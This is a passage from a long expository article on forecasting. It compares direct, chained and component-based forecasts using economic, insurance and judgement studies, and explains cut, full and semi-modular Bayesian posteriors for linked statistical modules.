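| Separate forecasts, each from its own history | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Direct forecast from the last total | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Direct forecast from a long record of totals | close to 1 | 1.44 |
| All parts modelled together | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Modelling all the parts together is best or equal best in both columns, but these figures assume that the forecaster knows the true coefficients. Suppose there are ten parts and each depends on last year's values of all ten. Forecasting the total from the parts then requires ten estimated coefficients, one for each part's last value, while a simple model of the total requires one. With n observations, each estimated coefficient adds roughly 1/n of the error variance. With 40 observations, estimation therefore adds 25 per cent to the error variance of the ten-coefficient model and 2.5 per cent to that of the simple model. Using the parts would have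 to cut the underlying error variance by 18 per cent for the two models to forecast equally well. With 400 observations, a cut of about 2 per cent would be enough. *Forecasting Aggregated Time Series Variables* (Luetkepohl, 2009) surveys the classical rankings and several complications that invalidate them.

For simple trends, direct and separate fits may give the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster uses ordinary least squares to fit one straight line to the logarithm of the number of claims, another to the logarithm of the average claim, and a third to the logarithm of the total cost, all over the same years. If the recorded cost equals the product of the two components every year, the first two lines add up exactly to the third, so the direct and separate forecasts are identical. The forecasts can differ when the records cover different years, when the recorded cost doesn't equal the product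 of the components, or when the components need models of different shapes.

The economists' dispute was largely about what happens when models are wrong. Theil (1954) showed that when individuals behave differently, the coefficients in an equation for the total mix the coefficients of many individual equations. This suggested that economists should model the individuals. In *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?*, Grunfeld and Griliches (1960) replied that economists rarely know enough to specify the individual equations correctly. An equation for one firm might omit influences that strongly affect that firm but cancel out across an industry, so the equation for the total could fit better. *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009) recounts Robert Solow's observation that this ran counter to one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices", its belief in disaggregation.

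Grunfeld and Griliches proposed choosing whichever approach explains the recorded total better. Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) extended this criterion to allow for errors correlated across equations, and applied it to employment in 40 British industries. It marginally favoured a single equation for manufacturing but strongly favoured separate equations for the economy as a whole, so it did not favour one approach throughout even a single dataset.

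For sums over time, such as a year's sales built from monthly figures, which fit forecasts better depends heavily on the model. Grigoryeva and Ortega (2012), in *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes*, review results showing that when the form of the model is right, a forecast estimated from monthly data is more accurate than one estimated from yearly totals. This holds even when the two would be equally accurate with known parameters, because ten years of data contain 120 months but only ten totals. They also propose a hybrid method that estimates the model on the monthly data, converts it into a model of yearly totals, and forecasts from the totals. In some of their examples, the hybrid is more accurate than the purely monthly method, although they expect the gains for a single series to be moderate.

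*To aggregate or not to aggregate* (Rostami-Tabar, Babai and Syntetos, 2021) studies forecasts made with simple exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. This method is generally not the best one for the demand patterns considered, and adding up the data before forecasting can then give better results than forecasting from the original series. Which approach works better depends on the length of the record, the forecast horizon and how strongly successive values are correlated. Earlier work by the same researchers found that strong positive correlation favours the original series, because the latest months are then good predictors of the next few.

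### Fitting a model for a decision

Operations researchers have found a similar result for decisions. Suppose a shop orders stock before it knows demand, and each unsold unit costs $1 while each unit of unmet demand costs $5. The best order meets demand five times out of six.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three ways to choose the order:

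- Estimate-then-optimize fits a model of demand by maximum likelihood and then calculates the best order under that model. Like a separate fit, it ignores the final goal while estimating.
- Integrated estimation-optimization uses the same demand model but chooses the parameters whose recommended order would have cost least on past data. This resembles a joint fit.
- Sample average approximation skips the demand model and picks the order that would have cost least on past data, much as a direct fit skips the components.

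Performance is measured by regret, the expected cost of the chosen order minus that of the best possible order. If the demand model has the right form and the sample is large, estimate-then-optimize is at least as good as the integrated method, which is at least as good as sample averaging. For any threshold, a better-ranked method's regret is no more likely to exceed it. If the model has the wrong form, the ranking reverses. The regret from sample averaging still falls to zero as data accumulate, but the regret from the other two methods can approach positive limits, and the limit for estimate-then-optimize is at least as high as the limit for the integrated method.

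A simplified version of one of their simulations shows why. Suppose demand is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so the best order is 3.97. A shop that knows the standard deviation only has to estimate the mean, and the variance of its order is 1/n. A shop that uses sample averaging has to estimate a high percentile of demand from the few largest values, and the variance of its order is about 2.2/n. Regret is roughly proportional to this variance, so the second shop's regret is also about 2.2 times as high.

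Suppose instead that the shop wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 5. Estimate-then-optimize gets the mean right but orders 7.84, which costs about $3.34 more than the best order, and more data do not reduce that loss. The integrated method can still reach the best order by estimating mean demand at −0.87, an absurd value for demand. A joint fit can distort its components in the same way to compensate for a faulty model, so a good forecast of the target does not show that the component estimates are right.

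In the large-sample theory, even the slightest error in the model can reverse the ranking, and every model is at least slightly wrong. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, call their earlier comparison "discontinuous" for this reason. For finite samples, they find that estimate-then-optimize can still have the lower risk of large regret when the model is nearly right, but the integrated method does better once the model is sufficiently wrong.

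In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) find that the best method depends on how misspecified the model is relative to the noise in the data. Estimate-then-optimize has the lowest regret when the misspecification is relatively small, and sample averaging has the lowest when it is relatively large. When misspecification and noise are similar in size, no method is best in general. Estimate-then-optimize then has the least variance and the most bias, sample averaging has the most variance and the least bias, and the integrated method is between them on both. These results match the two-year example, where 50 observations were too few for a small bias to matter much.

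Lan and colleagues also show that some faults barely affect the decision. If surplus and shortage cost the shop the same amount, the best order is the median of demand, which equals the mean in a normal distribution. The shop can then assume a standard deviation of 5 without losing anything. These theorems cover decisions based on independent observations, so they support the general argument about forecasts but do not give break-even points for a trending series.

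### What the choice depends on

Forecasters often have much longer records for the components than for the target. Suppose an insurer has 30 years of claim counts and average claim sizes but only three years of reliable accounts. Each component varies independently by 22 per cent from year to year, so the total varies by about 31 per cent. A direct fit to three years of accounts has a standard error of 18 per cent, while the standard error of a separate fit to 30 years of components is about 6 per cent. If the separate fit is also biased by 10 per cent, perhaps because the register misses late claims, its typical error rises to 11.5 per cent. Even then, the direct fit becomes more accurate only once the insurer has eight years of accounts. An insurer with no accounts, for example because it is entering a new market, can only build its forecast from components.

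Bias in the component models matters only through its effect on the combined forecast. If one component model is 20 per cent too high and the other 17 per cent too low, their product is about right. If both are 20 per cent too high, the product is 44 per cent too high. A forecaster who has some record of the target can check for bias by comparing the combined forecast with that record. *Forecasting* concludes that the choice between chained and direct forecasts is ultimately an empirical question that forecasting records can help to settle.

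A changing mix of components favours modelling them separately. Suppose a car policy costs an insurer $300 a year and a van policy costs $900. With 80 per cent cars, the average is $420, and a direct fit to past averages will predict about $420 again. If the insurer plans to raise the share of vans to half, it can easily calculate from the component costs that the average will be $600. But it has to predict the mix, and every ten percentage points of error in the share of vans changes the forecast by $60. Brueggemann and Luetkepohl (2011), in *Forecasting Contemporaneous Aggregates with Stochastic Aggregation Weights*, study totals whose weights change unpredictably, and the component-based forecasts they compare include predictions of the weights as well as the parts.

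An insurer's mix of business can change without any decision by the insurer, because some lines grow faster than others. If one line costs $100 million and grows by 2 per cent a year, and another costs $10 million and grows by 30 per cent, the total initially grows by 4.5 per cent. Extending that rate for ten years gives $172 million, but the two lines would add up to $260 million. By contrast, if two factors each grow at a constant rate, their product does too, so a direct fit to the product can work well until one factor slows down. A forecaster who expects a slowdown, say because an insurer is running out of new customers, can build it into the model of that component. A direct fit won't reflect the slowdown until it appears in the totals.

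## What do forecasting records in economics, insurance and human judgement show?

Economists have the best records for testing these procedures, because statistical agencies have published hundreds of series every month for decades. Researchers can therefore repeat a backtest from each month in turn. Insurance claims provide evidence on forecasts that multiply components together. Experiments on human judgement test whether people estimate a quantity better when they split it into parts.

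### Chained and direct forecasts of 170 series

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) ran a backtest of this kind on 170 monthly US economic series in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*. The series ran from 1959 to 2002 and covered output, employment, construction, interest rates, prices and wages. Starting in 1979, they re-estimated every model each month and forecast each series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, which gave 264 to 285 forecasts per horizon for most series.

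The chained forecasts used a one-month model, and the direct forecasts used a separate regression for each horizon. Both predicted a series from its own recent months. The researchers tried four rules for how many months to include with each type of forecast, making eight methods in total. One rule used 4 months and another used 12. The other two set the number, up to 12, using either the Bayes information criterion (BIC), which tends to select few months, or the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which tends to select more.

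A chained method had the smallest mean squared error for 70 per cent of the series at 3 months, 75 per cent at 6 months, 79 per cent at 12 months and 81 per cent at 24 months. The margins were mostly small. The table below gives the direct forecast's mean squared error divided by the chained forecast's, averaged over the series in each group, so figures above 1 favour chaining.

| Series | Past months in the model | 3 months ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
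|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 series other than prices, wages and money | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 135 series other than prices, wages and money | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 35 series on prices, wages and money | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35 series on prices, wages and money | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

A ratio of 1.09 in squared error means the direct forecast's typical error was only about 4 per cent larger. But for one series in ten, the direct forecast's squared error at 24 months was at least 20 per cent higher, whichever rule was used to choose the number of past months.

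The direct forecasts probably did relatively worse at long horizons because there was so little data to fit them to. A forecaster in 1979 had about 240 one-month changes to fit, but only ten non-overlapping two-year changes. If that explanation is right, the gap in accuracy should narrow as records lengthen, and it did narrow slightly in the second half of the test period.

The one-month models were also misspecified. Marcellino and colleagues compared the two procedures on 200 simulated datasets in which the four-month model was exactly right. In the real data, the direct forecasts' ratio at 3 months averaged 0.99 across all 170 series, and no simulated dataset produced an average that low. The direct forecasts were therefore correcting a real fault in the short chained models. But the correction reduced squared error by only about 1 per cent, and at longer horizons the extra estimation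 error from fitting a direct model outweighed it.

Prices, wages and money were the exception. When both models used four past months of data, the direct forecast cut squared error at 12 months by an average of 13 per cent, and by 43 per cent or more for one series in ten. This advantage disappeared when both models used twelve past months.

Monthly inflation contains many temporary jumps, so a good forecast has to average over a long stretch of the past. For eight price and wage series on which direct forecasts did especially well, the researchers estimated the moving-average coefficient, which measures how long this stretch is. The estimates ranged from 0.50 to 0.94. In the simplest model with such a coefficient, a value of 0.9 means that each month should count 0.9 times as much as the month after it, so the latest four months should get only 34 per cent of the total weight and the latest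 twelve 72 per cent. A model that uses only four months of data leaves out most of the useful history, and chaining its forecasts repeats the mistake at every step. A forecaster could fix this by giving the one-month-ahead model more history, without switching to a direct fit.

The researchers also added a second series to each model, using 2,000 randomly drawn pairs of series. A direct regression on twelve past months of both series has 25 coefficients, compared with 13 for a single series. At 24 months ahead, the direct forecast's average squared error was 16 per cent higher than the chained forecast's with two series and 10 per cent higher with one.

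Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2011), in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, used the same 170 series. In their simulations, chaining did better in small samples and at long horizons. *Multi‐step forecasting in the presence of breaks* reports that both studies found chaining typically did better on these data, especially when the models included many past months.

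McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017) extended the comparison to conditional forecasts, which assume a future path for one variable, such as an interest rate, and predict another. Over comparable samples, their results reinforced the earlier ones. But when they used only data from the calmer period that began in the mid-1980s, direct forecasts did much better, especially for nominal variables such as prices. All three studies use US macroeconomic data, and two use the same series, so they are not independent tests. The case for chaining is therefore strong for one country and period, but weaker for others.

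### Inflation and its parts

A consumer price index is a weighted average of price indices for groups such as food and energy, so a forecaster can predict inflation directly or add up forecasts for the groups. The choice between these methods became a practical question in 1999, when the European Central Bank took over monetary policy for the euro area, but there was very little data to help answer it. Hubrich (2005) found in *Forecasting euro area inflation* that adding up component forecasts did not necessarily help predict inflation twelve months ahead.

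Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, examined a third option for the same problem, which is to include component data in a model of the total. This is similar to a joint fit and doesn't require forecasting the components' weights.

They used monthly euro-area prices from 1992 to 2001, split into unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods, energy and services. They made forecasts from the start of 1998 to the end of 2000 and measured the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), which the table gives in percentage points of annual inflation. For the first two rows, they used the BIC to choose the number of past months.

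| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, from its own past | 0.137 | 0.431 | 0.740 |
| Five parts, each from its own past, then added up | 0.139 | 0.478 | 0.880 |
| Five parts modelled together, then added up | 0.151 | 0.670 | 1.402 |
| Total, from the past month of the total and all five parts | 0.143 | 0.451 | 0.800 |
| Total, from past values of the total and parts chosen by an automatic procedure | 0.134 | 0.465 | 0.832 |
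| Total, assuming average monthly inflation continues | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.766 |

One month ahead, the methods were nearly equal in accuracy. The best one used component data, but it beat the simple model of the total by only 0.003 percentage points. Twelve months ahead, adding up separate forecasts gave an error 19 per cent larger than forecasting the total from its own past. Modelling the five parts together gave almost twice the error. The joint model has 55 coefficients, which had to be estimated from only 73 months of data for the first forecasts.

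Putting component data into the model of the total gave better twelve-month inflation forecasts than adding up component forecasts. But it did worse than assuming that inflation would continue at its average rate, so the components' recent history helped little that far ahead.

The choice of statistical criterion mattered more than the choice between total and parts. Using the AIC instead of the BIC to choose the number of past months raised the twelve-month error for the total from 0.740 to 0.921, but raised the error for the added-up parts only from 0.880 to 0.904, so the ranking reversed. The 36 twelve-month forecasts also overlap heavily and cover only about three separate years of outcomes. Hendry and Hubrich did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, because such tests are unreliable with so few forecasts.

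According to Hubrich, the added-up forecasts performed poorly partly because unexpected shocks moved several components in the same direction, so the errors did not cancel. Some components were also volatile and hard to predict from their past values.

The relationships between the components changed as well. The correlation between monthly changes in service prices and in the total was 0.71 in the data up to January 1998, but 0.49 in the data up to December 2001. The weight of energy fell by 6.5 per cent in 1999, then rose by 3.4 per cent in 2000 and 5.6 per cent in 2001. A coefficient that reflects the old weights and correlations will overstate or understate how much a component's movements matter for the total.

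Benalal, Diaz del Hoyo and colleagues (2004), in *To aggregate or not to aggregate? Euro area inflation forecasting*, also found that forecasting overall inflation directly was clearly better than adding up component forecasts 12 and 18 months ahead, with mixed results at shorter horizons. For inflation excluding unprocessed food and energy, however, adding up component forecasts was more accurate, and Hubrich found the same. This suggests that unprocessed food and energy, the two most volatile groups, caused much of the error in the summed forecasts of overall inflation. Benalal and colleagues also split the euro area by country instead of by product, using its four largest economies, and found no apparent gain from adding up the national forecasts.

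Hendry and Hubrich's data also allow a small test of chaining. Their chained twelve-month forecast of the total had an error of 0.740 percentage points, while a direct twelve-month regression had an error of 0.779. In a series of direct regressions, they added one price component at a time to the model of the total. Only unprocessed food reduced the error at all three horizons, by 0.5 per cent at one month, 4 per cent at six and 4.5 per cent at twelve. A forecaster in 1998 could not have known that this component would be the useful one. When Hendry and Hubrich extended the data to 2004, hardly any model with component data beat the model without them.

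Hendry and Hubrich divided US inflation into food, industrial goods, services and energy. With data starting in 1990, using the components improved forecasts of overall inflation one month ahead but not at longer horizons. With data starting in 1980, it also improved the twelve-month forecasts, whether the model included a single component or a few common factors, which are series that capture movements shared by all four. The first factor explained 75 per cent of the variation in the components' annual inflation in the longer sample, compared with 57 per cent in the shorter one. In the longer sample, it could therefore represent most of the component data with only a few extra coefficients.

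That result needs some care, because adding the 1980s data made every model's twelve-month forecasts less accurate. Component data looked more useful by comparison on the longer sample, but the forecaster would still have done better to use the shorter one, where component data did not help at that horizon.

Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, extended the case for the third option, putting component data into the model of the total. They showed that if parameters shift at the moment of the forecast, all the methods become less accurate, but their ranking does not change. Differences between the methods come from misspecification and estimation error, which a forecaster can limit by selecting a few component series or summarising them. In simulations, the third option improved forecasts, and they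 report that results for US inflation before and after 1984 agreed with their predictions. Their earlier results for the euro area give this option much less support.

Other research at the European Central Bank found that adding up component forecasts could significantly improve accuracy. Central Banking's *ECB paper identifies benefits of forecast aggregation* describes this work, by Colin Bermingham and Antonello D'Agostino, on price data from the United States and the euro area. Their models forecast each component from a set of common factors as well as its own past values. A model of food prices could therefore respond to a change that had first appeared in energy prices, which a model based on food prices alone would miss. So part of the disagreement between these studies may be about how to forecast components rather than whether to use them.

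### Claim frequency and claim size

In motor insurance, the components are multiplied instead of added. *Predicting Components of a Target Value Versus Predicting the Target Value Directly* reports that multiplying separate predictions of claim frequency and claim size predicted the yearly cost per customer better than a model trained directly on that cost, even though it is the quantity the insurer cares about. If the ten algorithms in the comparison were trained on the same claims, their agreement shows that the result does not depend on one algorithm, but it is weaker evidence than agreement across ten insurers would be.

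Fitting claim frequency and claim size separately can have an advantage because they may depend on different things. Suppose an insurer has 4,000 claims, 400 of them from young drivers, and the standard deviation of a claim is twice the average claim. Suppose also that young drivers claim more often than others but their claims cost no more on average.

A separate fit can estimate the young drivers' claim frequency from their own 400 claims, with a standard error of 5 per cent. It can estimate the average claim size from all 4,000 claims, with a standard error of about 3 per cent. The product of the two estimates has a standard error of about 6 per cent. A direct fit to the young drivers' total cost has a standard error of 11 per cent, because large random differences in claim size obscure the effect of age on frequency.

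This advantage comes entirely from the assumption that age does not affect claim size. Without that assumption, the insurer has to estimate the average claim from the same 400 claims, with a standard error of 10 per cent. The product then has a standard error of 11 per cent, the same as in the direct fit. If the assumption is wrong, the separate fit gives a precise but biased answer. An insurer with many policies can check the assumption by comparing the claim sizes of young and older drivers.

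### Splitting a question into parts

People without a dataset can also split a question into components and estimate each one from what they know. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group answered each question directly, for example how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. The other group estimated parts of the answer, such as the number of people in the country, the average family size and the share of families with a camera, and the researchers calculated the answer from these estimates. Splitting the questions gave more accurate answers, especially on subjects that people knew little about.

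MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, examined when splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. They first reanalysed two published studies and found that splitting improved accuracy for nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, meaning very large numbers that people could not estimate with any confidence, but not for six other problems. They then ran new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again reduced the error for extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates of the others worse.

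This pattern is plausible given how errors combine. Suppose people are typically wrong by a factor of 10 when they guess a large, unfamiliar number directly, but by a factor of 2 when they guess each of four parts that multiply to give it. If the four errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4, so splitting helps a lot. For a familiar quantity, people might typically be wrong by a factor of 1.5 when they guess directly and 1.3 on each of four parts. The product is then typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7, so guessing directly is more accurate.

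Splitting an estimate into four independent parts improves accuracy only if the typical error on each part, measured in orders of magnitude, is less than half the error of a direct guess. Each part can be wrong by a factor of up to 3.2 if the direct guess is wrong by a factor of 10, but by only about 1.2 if the direct guess is wrong by a factor of 1.5. The requirement becomes stricter if people tend to err in the same direction on every part. Four underestimates by a factor of 2 give a product 16 times too low, which is worse than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 10.

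In the film study, the researchers chose the parts and could pick ones that people knew something about. Someone who splits a question without help may choose parts that are no easier to estimate than the whole, or leave one out. The film question was also about a past year. Forecasters have to predict how each part will change, so even a part they know well today may add a large error.

### The number of observations and the stability of the parts

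In all three records, components help when they let forecasters use more information for each quantity they must estimate. Chaining uses 240 monthly changes instead of ten two-year changes, and applies the same few coefficients at every step. A model of claim size can use every driver's claims. In the film question, people can use what they know about the population even if they know nothing about film sales.

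The euro-area forecasters gained much less from their components. Each price group had the same short record as the total, between 73 and 108 months, so five models had many more coefficients to estimate without a longer history. Common factors could succeed where a full model of all the parts failed because they bring in component data but add only a few coefficients.

More observations help only if the process that produced them still operates. The US price data from the 1980s contained more variation, but inflation had since become more stable, and including those years made twelve-month forecasts worse. An insurer's 4,000 claims are a better guide to next year's costs if repair prices and driving habits have stayed much the same. When components change, separate models help only if they track the changes better than a model of the total does. In the euro-area data, large shocks moved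 several components together, and the separate models predicted these shocks no better than the model of the total did.

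## How can components be fitted together, and when should they be kept apart?

The insurer's joint fit raised the estimated number of claims from 100 to 110 because the accounts showed more spending than the register and claim files implied. If the accounts include legal fees unrelated to the number of claims, the increase made the estimate worse. An analyst who suspects this can use the accounts to estimate one component but not the other, or limit their influence on both.

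### Two modules, three procedures

Statisticians call the parts of such a model modules. Suppose one module estimates the usual number of claims, θ₁, from the register, Y₁, and another estimates the average claim, θ₂, from the accounts, Y₂. Because the accounts record only totals, the second module also needs a value for θ₁.

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over a parameter's possible values, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data. The result, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior. The expression p(θ₁ | Y₁) means the posterior for θ₁ given the register. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *Better together?*, compare three ways of connecting the modules:

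plug-in: p(θ₂ | θ̂₁, Y₂), where θ̂₁ is a single estimate of θ₁

full posterior: p(θ₁ | Y₁, Y₂) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂)

cut posterior: p(θ₁ | Y₁) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂)

With the plug-in procedure, the insurer estimates 100 claims and calculates the average claim as if that number were exact. With the cut posterior, it considers every number of claims that the register supports, and works out the average claim for each. The full posterior also lets the accounts change the range for the number of claims, through what statisticians call feedback:

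p(θ₁ | Y₁, Y₂) ∝ p(θ₁ | Y₁) × p(Y₂ | θ₁)

The last factor is the feedback term. It measures how probable the accounts would be for each number of claims, averaged over the prior for the average claim size. If that prior allows almost any average claim size, the accounts are about equally probable for every plausible number of claims, so the full and cut posteriors are nearly the same. But if the insurer is confident that claims average about $2,000, accounts showing $266,000 suggest 133 claims, and the full posterior moves towards that number.

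The cut posterior carries uncertainty from earlier steps into later ones, much as Murphy and Topel's correction does for standard errors. Lipman and Rodriguez work out the plug-in, cut and full posterior procedures exactly for a chain of two regressions. The plug-in and cut procedures give the same central estimate, but the plug-in range is narrower. The full posterior gives a more precise estimate if the analyst knows how noisy each step is, but it can be much less precise than the cut posterior if the analyst gets the ratio of the two noise levels badly wrong.

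### Drawing from the cut posterior

An analyst can rarely write down a cut posterior as a formula, but can draw from it as follows:

1. Fit the first module to Y₁ alone and draw a value of θ₁ from its posterior.
2. Hold that value fixed, fit the second module to Y₂, and draw one value of θ₂.
3. Store the pair and calculate the target from it.
4. Repeat with a new draw of θ₁, several thousand times if possible, and take percentiles of the stored targets.

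The second step is slow because each draw from the first usually needs its own run of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces draws through a long sequence of random moves. Lipman and Rodriguez used 200 moves for each of 10,000 draws in a model of voting in the US House of Representatives. The full posterior still took longer to compute, because its sampler needed almost five times as many iterations as the first module alone.

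Jedhoff and colleagues note that naive samplers for the cut posterior can fail to settle on a well-defined distribution, so their results may depend on details of the algorithm. This is a risk of saving time by taking an ordinary sampler for the full model and deleting the feedback from its updates.

### A small good sample and a large biased one

Liu, Bayarri and Berger (2009) devised a standard example of harmful feedback, which Jacob and colleagues reproduced with simulated data. The example has 100 good measurements, whose mean is the quantity θ₁, and 1,000 others that may all be off by the same amount, θ₂, so that their mean is θ₁ + θ₂. Both sets have a standard deviation of 1. A compound forecast has the same structure on the logarithmic scale, with θ₁ and θ₂ as the components and the larger sample as the record of the target.

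The true values are θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. The analyst's priors are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for θ₁ but only 0.1 for the bias, which is far too optimistic. In the simulated data, the small sample has a mean of about 0.06 and the large one a mean of about 1.04. These figures give the following estimates, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets:

| Procedure | θ₁ (true value 0) | Bias θ₂ (true value 1) |
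|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.06, treated as exact | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.95) |
| Cut posterior | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.25) | 0.89 (0.70 to 1.08) |
| Full posterior | 0.52 (0.38 to 0.67) | 0.47 (0.33 to 0.61) |

The full posterior uses eleven times as much data to estimate θ₁, yet its estimate is much worse and its range is narrower. Under the prior, the bias is probably within 0.2 of zero, so the larger sample's mean of 1.04 implies that θ₁ is close to 1, whereas the small sample implies that it is close to 0. The full posterior combines these conflicting estimates and ends up about halfway between them.

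Even an unlimited supply of the biased data, with the same mean, would not help, because the full estimate of θ₁ would move to 0.55. A wider prior for the bias would help a great deal. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives a full estimate of 0.07. Cutting the feedback therefore protects the estimate of θ₁ from a mistake that the analyst could also have fixed directly. Comparing the two sample means would have revealed the mistake here, because they differ by almost seven times the standard deviation that the model predicts for their difference.

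The full posterior is better when the bias is small. With θ₁ still at zero and the same priors, its estimate of θ₁ has a lower expected squared error than the cut estimate if the true bias is below about 0.17, and a higher one if the bias is above that.

Jacob and colleagues also scored each procedure's predictions by adding up the log probabilities it gave to successive observations, so higher scores are better. For the small sample, the posterior from that sample alone scored −144.5 and the full posterior scored −165. Even the prior, which uses no data, did better than the full posterior, at −151.4.

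The ranking was different for the large sample. The model fitted to that sample alone scored −1,402.7, the full posterior −1,423.2, and the cut and plug-in procedures both −1,443.4. If the large sample is the record of the target, a direct fit forecasts it best, followed by a joint fit and then a separate fit, as theory predicts for misspecified components. Most of the gap in scores comes from the earliest predictions. After all 1,000 observations, the full posterior puts the large sample's mean at 0.99 and the cut posterior at 0.95, so their forecasts are nearly the same.

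Jacob and colleagues recommend choosing the distribution for θ₁ that best predicts the first module's own data, because that module gives the parameter its meaning. Here, they choose the cut posterior. Their recommendation is good for someone who wants to know θ₁ or will reuse the estimate in another forecast. A forecaster who only needs to predict the target may do better with a joint or direct fit.

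The same conflict appears in real data on human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. One module estimates infection rates in 13 countries from surveys. The other assumes that the logarithm of the cancer rate rises linearly with the infection rate, which is probably too simple. In the full posterior, this assumption pulls some countries' estimated infection rates away from the survey results, which lowers the score for predicting the survey data from −64.8 to −74.9.

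For predicting cancer cases, the full posterior scored about 109 points higher than the cut posterior, which scored about 340 points higher than the plug-in procedure. The gap of roughly 340 points arises entirely because the plug-in procedure leaves out uncertainty about infection rates.

### Choosing how much feedback to allow

Cutting all feedback can waste good data. *Fast Approximate Modular Inference for Option Price Prediction* (2024) considers a model in which share prices and option prices depend on some of the same parameters. The cut version of the model estimates those parameters without the option prices, which makes the estimates more robust to errors in the option-pricing module but loses substantial information.

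Carmona and Nicholls (2020) proposed semi-modular inference, which allows part of the feedback through. In their version, the analyst raises the likelihood of the second module's data to a power η, called the influence parameter. A value of 0 gives the cut posterior and a value of 1 gives the full posterior. *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Spatial Frequency Fields and Sample Locations* (2024) describes the sampling. The analyst first draws θ₁ and a temporary value of θ₂ from

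p(θ₁) p(θ₂) × p(Y₁ | θ₁) × p(Y₂ | θ₁, θ₂)^η

The analyst then discards the temporary θ₂ and draws a new one from p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y₂), as in the cut posterior. The power therefore limits only Y₂'s influence on the estimate of θ₁.

Even a low η can allow a lot of feedback. In the biased-sample example, an η of 0.1 makes the 1,000 biased measurements count as 100, but the estimate of θ₁ falls only from 0.52 to 0.38. An η of 0.01 lowers it to 0.14. Because the second module has so much data, most of the useful values of η are very close to zero.

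Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, mix the two posteriors for θ₁ instead, with weight ω on the full posterior and 1 − ω on the cut. For a single parameter, one of their rules for the weight is

ω = (cut variance − full variance) / (cut mean − full mean)²

The weight is capped at 1, and it is 0 if the full variance is not the smaller of the two. The numerator measures how much precision the feedback adds, and the denominator measures how far the feedback moves the estimate. In the biased-sample example, the weight is 0.02 and the mixed estimate of θ₁ is 0.07. If the large sample's mean had been 0.3, the weight would have been 0.36, and at 0.2 it would have been 1.

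Frazier and Nott compare the procedures by posterior risk. With squared error, this is the average squared distance between the true value and a draw from the posterior, so it counts both bias and variance. They focus on errors in the second module that are too small for a test to detect reliably. In their large-sample theory, the full posterior then has the lowest variance but an unknown bias, while the cut posterior estimates θ₁ without bias but less precisely.

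Mixing the cut and full posteriors with a suitable weight provably gives a risk no higher than the cut posterior's, whatever the size and direction of the bias within this setting. The theorem requires the precision lost by cutting to be spread over several parameters, and one version requires more than two. The mixture's risk is also no higher than the full posterior's if the bias is large enough compared with the precision gained. If the second module is badly wrong, the weight on the full posterior goes to zero as data accumulate, and the mixture becomes the cut posterior.

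The proof doesn't cover the biased-sample example, where θ₁ is a single number. In simulations of a modified version of that example, the mixture still had lower squared error for θ₁ than the cut posterior at every level of contamination, though the two were very close at the highest level. When Frazier and Nott scored θ₁ together with one parameter from the second module, the mixture did slightly worse than the cut posterior under heavy contamination.

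In another simulation, Frazier and Nott generated 100 groups of observations, gave one group an unusual mean, and estimated how much the observations varied within that group. With five observations per group and an extreme mean, the full posterior's risk was more than 800 times the cut posterior's, and the mixture's risk matched the cut posterior's. With 10 to 100 observations per group and a less extreme mean, the mixture's risk was 17 to 27 per cent below the cut posterior's and was below the full posterior's.

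The right weight depends on the quantity being estimated. In an archaeological dataset on early Mesopotamian farming, the rule gave a weight of zero for the parameter of main interest but between 0.2 and 1 for five others. A forecaster should therefore calculate the weight for the specific quantity being forecast. If the mixture gives any weight to a biased full posterior, its ranges are not calibrated, even if its risk is low.

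Researchers have also chosen the amount of feedback by testing predictions on held-out data. This gets harder with several modules, because each may need its own influence parameter. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) uses a continuous search over all these parameters at once. Its models have one module for each variable's distribution and a copula that describes how the variables move together. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) compares several families of semi-modular posteriors that agree when the influence parameter is 0 or 1 but differ in between, so a value of 0.5 may allow different amounts of feedback in different families.

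### Cheaper computation

Jedhoff and colleagues reduce the computation needed for the cut posterior by running the full sampler for only a few draws of θ₁. For the other draws, they reuse the existing values of θ₂ and give more weight to those that fit the new θ₁ better. A diagnostic detects when the new posterior is too different from the old ones for this to work. *Enhancing Approximate Modular Bayesian Inference by Emulating the Conditional Posterior* (2024) instead uses a fast statistical approximation of how the posterior for θ₂ changes with θ₁.

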